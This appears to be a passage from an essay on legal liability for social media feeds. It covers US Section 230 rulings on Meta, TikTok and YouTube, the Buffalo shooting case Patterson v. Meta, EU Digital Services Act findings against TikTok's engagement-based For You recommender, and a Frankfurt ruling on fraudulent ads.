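Plaintiffs have done better when they challenge a platform's design or a company's public statements instead of what users posted. Massachusetts accused Meta of designing Instagram to make children use it compulsively and of misleading the public about its safety. In April 2026 the state's highest court held unanimously that Section 230 doesn't block these claims.

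The Massachusetts judges held that Section 230 doesn't bar a claim about a feed just because the claim involves published posts, as every such claim does at some point. The claim has to treat the company as a publisher, and they thought these claims concerned Meta's own conduct. In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026), Goldman objects that the judges analysed the word "publisher" at length but ignored "speaker", which appears next to it in the statute.

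The court's reasoning is strongest for claims of deception. If Meta tells parents that Instagram is safe while its own research suggests otherwise, Meta is responsible for the false statement, regardless of who wrote the posts on Instagram. The reasoning is weaker for claims about design, because a feature that decides which post comes next can be described both as part of a product and as a way of publishing.

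In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said that she had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since childhood and that this had damaged her mental health. Her lawyers used internal documents about goals for time spent to argue that the companies had designed the apps to cause compulsive use. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The jury awarded $6 million, half of it to punish the companies, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta.

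That week a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. It set penalties of $375 million. On 6 August a judge in the same case ruled that Section 230 does not protect the design of Meta's products, its algorithms or the features that encourage engagement.

A verdict decides one dispute and doesn't bind other courts. These two verdicts show that jurors will accept such claims after hearing the evidence. They don't establish that a particular scoring formula harms children in general, which neither jury had to decide.

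### When a platform can appeal

A few days after the New Mexico ruling, the Ninth Circuit made it harder for platforms to avoid trials. Meta and TikTok had asked it to overturn rulings that let parts of a large group of addiction cases proceed. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Nguyen (2026) wrote for a panel that dismissed Meta's appeals because it did not yet have jurisdiction to hear them. The central point, quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026), is that Section 230 gives "a defense to liability—not immunity from suit".

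A defendant with immunity from suit can appeal at once if a judge refuses to dismiss the case, because the law is meant to spare it the trial itself. A defendant with an ordinary defence usually has to wait until the case ends. Trial judges in the Ninth Circuit can still dismiss a claim under Section 230 at the start, but if they refuse, the platform will normally have to hand over documents, question witnesses and perhaps go to trial before an appeal court considers the question. The decision came just before one such trial (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*).

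Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) criticises the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to Fight Long and Costly Lawsuits* and warns that it will affect services large and small. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) also objects to the ruling. Long lawsuits are a much more serious concern for a small forum than for Meta. A forum with two employees may settle a weak claim or delete the disputed posts because it can't afford to defend itself in court.

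But dismissing a case early keeps the evidence hidden. Much of what outsiders know about the weight Facebook gave to angry reactions came from a leak, and lawsuits are one of the few other ways to get internal company documents. Massachusetts handled the timing differently, as its highest court let Meta appeal early and then ruled against it.

### The Buffalo shooting

On 14 May 2022, 18-year-old Payton Gendron killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He had absorbed the racist "Great Replacement" theory online. Survivors and relatives of the dead sued Meta, YouTube, Reddit, Snap and others, saying the companies had designed addictive products that helped radicalise him. KSL's *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* reports that Gendron had called himself an internet "addict" in his diary.

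The plaintiffs conceded that the racist content was lawful speech and that the companies were not liable for publishing it. They said they were suing the companies only as product designers. A trial judge let the cases go ahead in 2024, but an appeals court reversed that decision in July 2025 by three votes to two. It reasoned that the harm depended on the content, however the plaintiffs described their case, because nobody could plausibly claim that Gendron would have committed the murders if he had become addicted to cat videos.

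On 23 November 2026, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, dismissed the cases in *Patterson v. Meta* by four votes to three, but mostly for another reason. In an unsigned opinion of fewer than 1,000 words, the majority held that the shooting was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how Meta, YouTube, Reddit and Snap had designed their platforms. It reasoned that Gendron's decision to commit murder was so extraordinary that it broke the chain of causation.

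In the Buffalo shooting case, the majority did not decide whether Section 230 protected four of the companies. WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* reports this, and the opinion's wording, quoted in Goldman (2026), *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, supports it. A summary above the Reuters article in The Straits Times' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* wrongly says that the ruling kept the companies' immunity under the statute. Section 230 mattered only for Amazon, its streaming service Twitch, Discord and 4chan. The plaintiffs had tried to get around the statute in those claims by alleging addictive features, but had not said what the features were.

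The majority also confined its decision to cases in which addictive features harmed the shooter rather than the plaintiffs. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, went further in a separate opinion. She had little doubt that a young user could plead a sufficient link between a platform's design and damage to their own mental health. But the shooter in this case, Gendron, had researched and planned his attack at length, and she knew of no court that had found provocative content to be the legal cause of a violent crime. She warned that liability would be very broad if a correlation between social media and one user's crime were enough to establish it.

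John Elmore, a lawyer for several of the families, thinks this is absurd, because Gendron could sue over his addiction but the people he shot could not. The result is uncomfortable, but it follows from the test. A company can easily foresee that a feed built to hold attention will make some users lose sleep or feel worse, but it is much harder to foresee that one of them will plan a massacre.

The three dissenting judges have a good argument. Judge Jenny Rivera wrote that a jury should decide whether mass shootings had become common enough to put the companies on notice. No one could have identified Gendron in advance, but a company with a very large audience might know that its recommendations regularly reach people close to violence, even if it can't name them. The majority focused on one young man's extraordinary act, while the dissent considered the risk across the whole audience, as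 platforms do when making most of their own decisions. To win, the families would still have had to show that the feed's design raised that risk.

### How far liability should go

The best argument for liability is that damages would give a company a financial reason to reduce harm. Its own tests measure time spent and returning users because those affect its income, but a user's eating disorder costs it nothing unless somebody makes it pay. The company is also better placed than a parent or a teenager to reduce such harm. Liability could be limited to harm that the company knew about, or would have found if it had looked, and could have reduced at a reasonable cost, so a platform would not have to answer for every bad post.

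Opponents of liability reply that platforms would protect themselves by hiding useful speech. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform earns one cent each time it shows a video about recovery from bulimia. If each showing has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a lawsuit costing $100,000, the expected cost is ten cents. The platform would do better to stop recommending the video, even if the video helps thousands of people, because the platform receives almost none of that benefit. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which supported the companies in the Buffalo case, expects liability to push platforms to censor controversial subjects in this way.

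This objection is strong against claims that depend on what a post says, but much weaker against claims over autoplay, endless scrolling or notifications at night. A platform can switch off autoplay for teenagers without deciding whether any video is dangerous, so it has no reason to hide one. *Section 230 Protects Platforms from Liability for Recommendation Algorithms*, by TechFreedom, a group that supports the companies, argues that these features are editorial choices too, and that engaging an audience is part of publishing. But an editor's freedom to choose what people read doesn't obviously cover features that make it hard for them to stop.

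The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, took a middle position in the Buffalo case. In its brief, *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), it favoured protecting the recommendation of speech but not harmful design decisions. The appeals court's remark about cat videos offers a rough way to distinguish the two. A claim is about design if the feature would do the same harm while showing harmless videos. Claims about lost sleep meet this test, but claims about radicalisation do not, because that harm depends on what the videos show.

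Claims over repetitive feeds of sad videos are harder to classify. The harm depends on what the videos are about, so such a claim looks like one about content, but TikTok's dispersion rule only spaces the videos out. If someone sued TikTok for withholding that safeguard from them, a court following the Fourth Circuit would probably call the spacing a way of arranging other people's videos and dismiss the claim. A court following the Massachusetts judges could treat the decision to withhold the safeguard as TikTok's own conduct.

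## What European law requires of the platforms

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires the largest platforms to look for dangers in their own services and reduce them. A platform that fails to do so breaks the law even if nobody can prove that it harmed anyone, whereas an American plaintiff has to show that a feed caused a particular injury. The duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube, Facebook and TikTok. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them.

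Under the DSA, a company is in breach if it fails to find out what its system would do. Ignorance is therefore a poor defence, even though a company that runs an unpredictable system can often claim it.

### Four duties

Article 34 requires platforms to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) notes that they may come from the design and use of a platform as well as from specific posts. The article explicitly requires companies to consider whether and how the design of their recommender systems influences each risk.

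Article 35 then requires the platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Outside auditors check each year whether a company has met its duties, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Article 27 requires disclosure and applies to smaller platforms too. A platform must set out the "main parameters" of its recommender in its terms and conditions, in plain language, including the criteria that matter most, and explain their relative importance (Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the text). A company can do this without publishing any weights. In the earlier worked example, cutting the comment weight from 5 to 2 reversed the order of two videos. Comments counted for more than likes under both weights, so the same description would have fitted both.

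Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like. TikTok meets this duty with a feed of regionally popular videos, but videos become popular by getting views and reactions, so such a feed can still favour videos that provoke them.

The option is also of little use if people can't find it. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram users had trouble finding the feed without profiling and couldn't save it permanently. On 2 October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled that Meta had breached Article 27, as Agence Europe's *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed* reports. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) calls the ruling the first of its kind and reports that Meta appealed but changed its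 design for Dutch users in January 2026. The ruling shows that private groups can enforce the Act in national courts without waiting for the Commission.

### How TikTok assessed its own risks

The companies write the Article 34 assessments themselves. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines TikTok's report for 2025. TikTok calls runs of similar videos "Concentrated Content". It acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what a user sees, and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video follows the rules. Having acknowledged these risks in its own report, TikTok can hardly claim it was unaware of them.

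The report gives much less information about the size of the risk. TikTok gives one set of ratings to a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also covers extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates the category's severity as medium-high and harm as likely, and lowers the overall risk from medium-high to medium after taking its safeguards into account. These ratings don't show how likely a rabbit hole is, or whether minors are more at risk than adults. Isola also found little about what TikTok shows people after they watch a first sad video, such as how often similar videos follow and whether they become more extreme.

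The evidence for the lower rating is weak. TikTok cites its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. These removals don't show whether dispersion, its main safeguard against repetition, works, because dispersion applies to videos that the rules allow, like most of the distressing ones in Chase Nasca's feed. TikTok doesn't state how much repetition dispersion permits, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". It measures its user controls by how many people use them, which doesn't show whether those users' feeds changed.

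TikTok writes that risks for adults may arise from "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". That is partly true, since the feed responds to what people watch, but it leaves out the recommender's contribution, which Article 34 specifically requires platforms to assess. A comparison like TikTok's long test on American users could show how many people get long runs of such videos with dispersion and how many get them without it.

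Other reviews found similar gaps. KGI's *Measuring Risk*, a report from a research institute at Georgetown University, compares Meta's and TikTok's European assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits. It finds that the assessments' descriptions of safeguards often differ significantly from what the documents reveal about how well those safeguards work. For example, TikTok can truthfully list its time reminder for teenagers as a safeguard, even though the reminder barely reduced their use in a test. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress on risks to elections and public debate in the second round of reports, which the platforms published in November 2025.

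### The findings of February and July 2026

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. It first dealt with other parts of the case, including advertising transparency, which TikTok settled in December 2025 with binding commitments, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*.

On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender together make TikTok addictive, in breach of the DSA. In its notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission argues that constant new videos put users into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use. It also says TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsion such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it.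 TikTok has both figures, so this part of the case doesn't depend on a theory of how the app affects users' brains.

The Commission judged that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls took too much time and skill for parents to use. It suggested switching off infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson calling the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the limit at about $11 billion.

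In July the Commission issued preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram, and separate ones on TikTok's accounts for minors. It objected that TikTok's For You feed could recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user. It said that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos in that feed. This change would extend a filter TikTok already applies to younger teenagers, and would not alter the recommendation algorithm's objective.

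### The case against the For You feed

On 6 November the Commission issued preliminary findings about TikTok's For You feed itself. Officials told journalists that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and that the case was "addressing a business model" (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission's summary, states that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends. Someone who keeps watching videos about weight loss gives the system evidence of interest, even if the videos make them feel worse. The same mechanism would show tennis fans more tennis, but according to the Commission, the harm comes from repeating certain subjects, such as sadness, isolation and body image,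 which may deepen anxiety or worsen an existing eating disorder.

Investigators chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including the "what I eat in a day" genre. They analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They also obtained internal documents and data, and one official said they had enough information without "the exact algorithm". That is plausible for showing that long runs of such videos occur, since test accounts can reveal them. Showing how often real users get them would require TikTok's own data.

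The Commission concluded that dispersion, which spaces out similar videos, does not make them rare enough. If dispersion still allowed one video in five to be sad, somebody who watches 500 videos a day would see 100 sad ones.

It was also unimpressed by the "not interested" button, because TikTok gives more weight to viewing time than to an explicit request to see less of something, according to the technology-law society SCL. Officials said that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. Kaplan and colleagues found the button more effective, but their test accounts rejected every video on a topic, which few people would do. Both findings may therefore be accurate.

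TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented the platform's architecture, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok also said it gives users direct and intuitive control. It has not said publicly which statements it considers wrong.

These findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply. The Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides whether to issue a binding decision and a fine.

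### A remedy that reaches the objective

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, make its controls easier to find, test the algorithm regularly and stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations. Removing viewing time would change the algorithm's objective, since predicted viewing time is one of the four terms in TikTok's leaked formula, whereas filters and dispersion only limit what the algorithm may show.

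But the system uses viewing time in three ways. The scoring formula includes a prediction of it, the models use a user's viewing time to predict other things, and staff judge new versions by it. SCL's summary of the remedy plainly covers the first use and probably the second. If staff still chose between versions by time spent, they would pick whichever weights on likes and comments kept people watching longest, so the system would still be tuned for viewing time after the formula stopped including it.

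A ban on the second use might also make it harder for platforms to act on users' explicit preferences. YouTube predicts viewers' survey ratings partly from how long they watch, and TikTok couldn't fully copy that method without using viewing time.

The Commission has proposed a KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. Because the rule would still allow engagement signals alongside others, a platform might comply by adding a survey term with a small weight. Facebook already uses survey answers as one input in ranking Reels.

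### Fraudulent advertisements in Germany

The For You case concerns lawful videos. For illegal content, the DSA keeps an older rule that a platform isn't liable for content it doesn't know about, provided it removes the content quickly once it finds out. A Frankfurt court refused Meta this protection in a ruling dated 16 September 2026.

Fraudsters advertised investments on Facebook and Instagram using the trademark of a German financial portal and the name and picture of its founder. The portal and its founder reported nearly 260 violations in August 2024 alone. Meta took up to 62 days to delete some of the material, and identical or similar advertisements reappeared, according to *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram*.

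Meta argued that it hadn't known about the individual advertisements. The judges replied that Meta does more than host them, because an automated auction decides which advertisement appears when, and algorithms also distribute users' posts. They contrasted this with a purely chronological feed. They relied on a June ruling by the European Court of Justice, under which a provider that controls what it displays can be liable. Outlook India's *German Court Rules Meta Liable For Fake Ads On Instagram, Facebook* reports that the judges ordered Meta to pay damages and disclose its revenue from the advertisements. Meta, which can still appeal, said it disagreed and pointed to its efforts to detect such advertisements.

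Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, objects that a company can rank a post automatically without knowing what it contains. If ranking is enough to lose the protection, Johnson argues, platforms would have to know about every illegal item they carry and might stop using algorithms that help small businesses find customers. Johnson, who writes for an American technology think tank, would prefer that governments pursue the fraudsters.

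The objection is serious, since Johnson's description of the European ruling would cover almost any ranked feed. But the Frankfurt judges based liability on control, so showing that Meta lacked knowledge does not fully answer them. Meta also had hundreds of reports, and the judges could probably have found it liable for the reported advertisements under the ordinary rule, since 62 days is not quick. The reasoning about algorithms matters most for copies that nobody has reported yet. It applies only to illegal content, so it wouldn't help a teenager whose feed is full of lawful videos about sadness.

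### How much repetition is too much

The DSA does not specify how many dieting videos make a rabbit hole, or how much a safeguard must reduce them to count as effective. Slaughter and May, a law firm, asks what the Commission must prove before it can force a platform to redesign itself, given that the redesign's first effect might be to destroy the platform's value to creators and advertisers. The Commission also keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok may contest the evidence against it, but another company can't easily check beforehand whether its own feed would pass.

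Dittmer (2026), who refers to research by Amnesty International as "our research", makes a similar complaint in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*. She welcomes the case but thinks that the Act's unclear standards make it hard for regulators to prove a breach. She wants binding design rules, and wants companies to have to prove that they comply.

A precise rule would be easier to enforce but easier to evade. If the limit were five dieting videos in a row, a platform could insert an unrelated video after every fifth. A limit on the share of such videos over a week would be harder to get around, though someone would still have to decide what counts as a dieting video. The same limit might be too loose for a person with an eating disorder and needlessly strict for a nutrition student.

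### What a feed without viewing time would show

Nobody outside TikTok knows what its feed would look like without viewing time. Removing one term from a scoring formula makes the others count for more. In the earlier worked example, with a weight of 2 on comments, the two videos scored as follows:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Points from likes and comments | 0.12 | **0.14** |
| Points from viewing time | **0.40** | 0.30 |
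| Total | **0.52** | 0.44 |

Without viewing time, B ranks higher because it is five times as likely to get a comment. Facebook gave comments a high weight in 2018, and publishers and political parties soon told the company that it was rewarding anger. TikTok could avoid this by also lowering its weight on comments, or by giving more weight to stated preferences, but the Commission would have to look at the whole formula to know whether TikTok had done so.

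Viewing time also gives TikTok useful information about what people skip, for example when somebody swipes past every sad video within two seconds. If TikTok ignored viewing time altogether, it would lose that information, and users would have to reject such videos explicitly. A narrower rule could let TikTok count a quick skip against a video without counting a long view in its favour.
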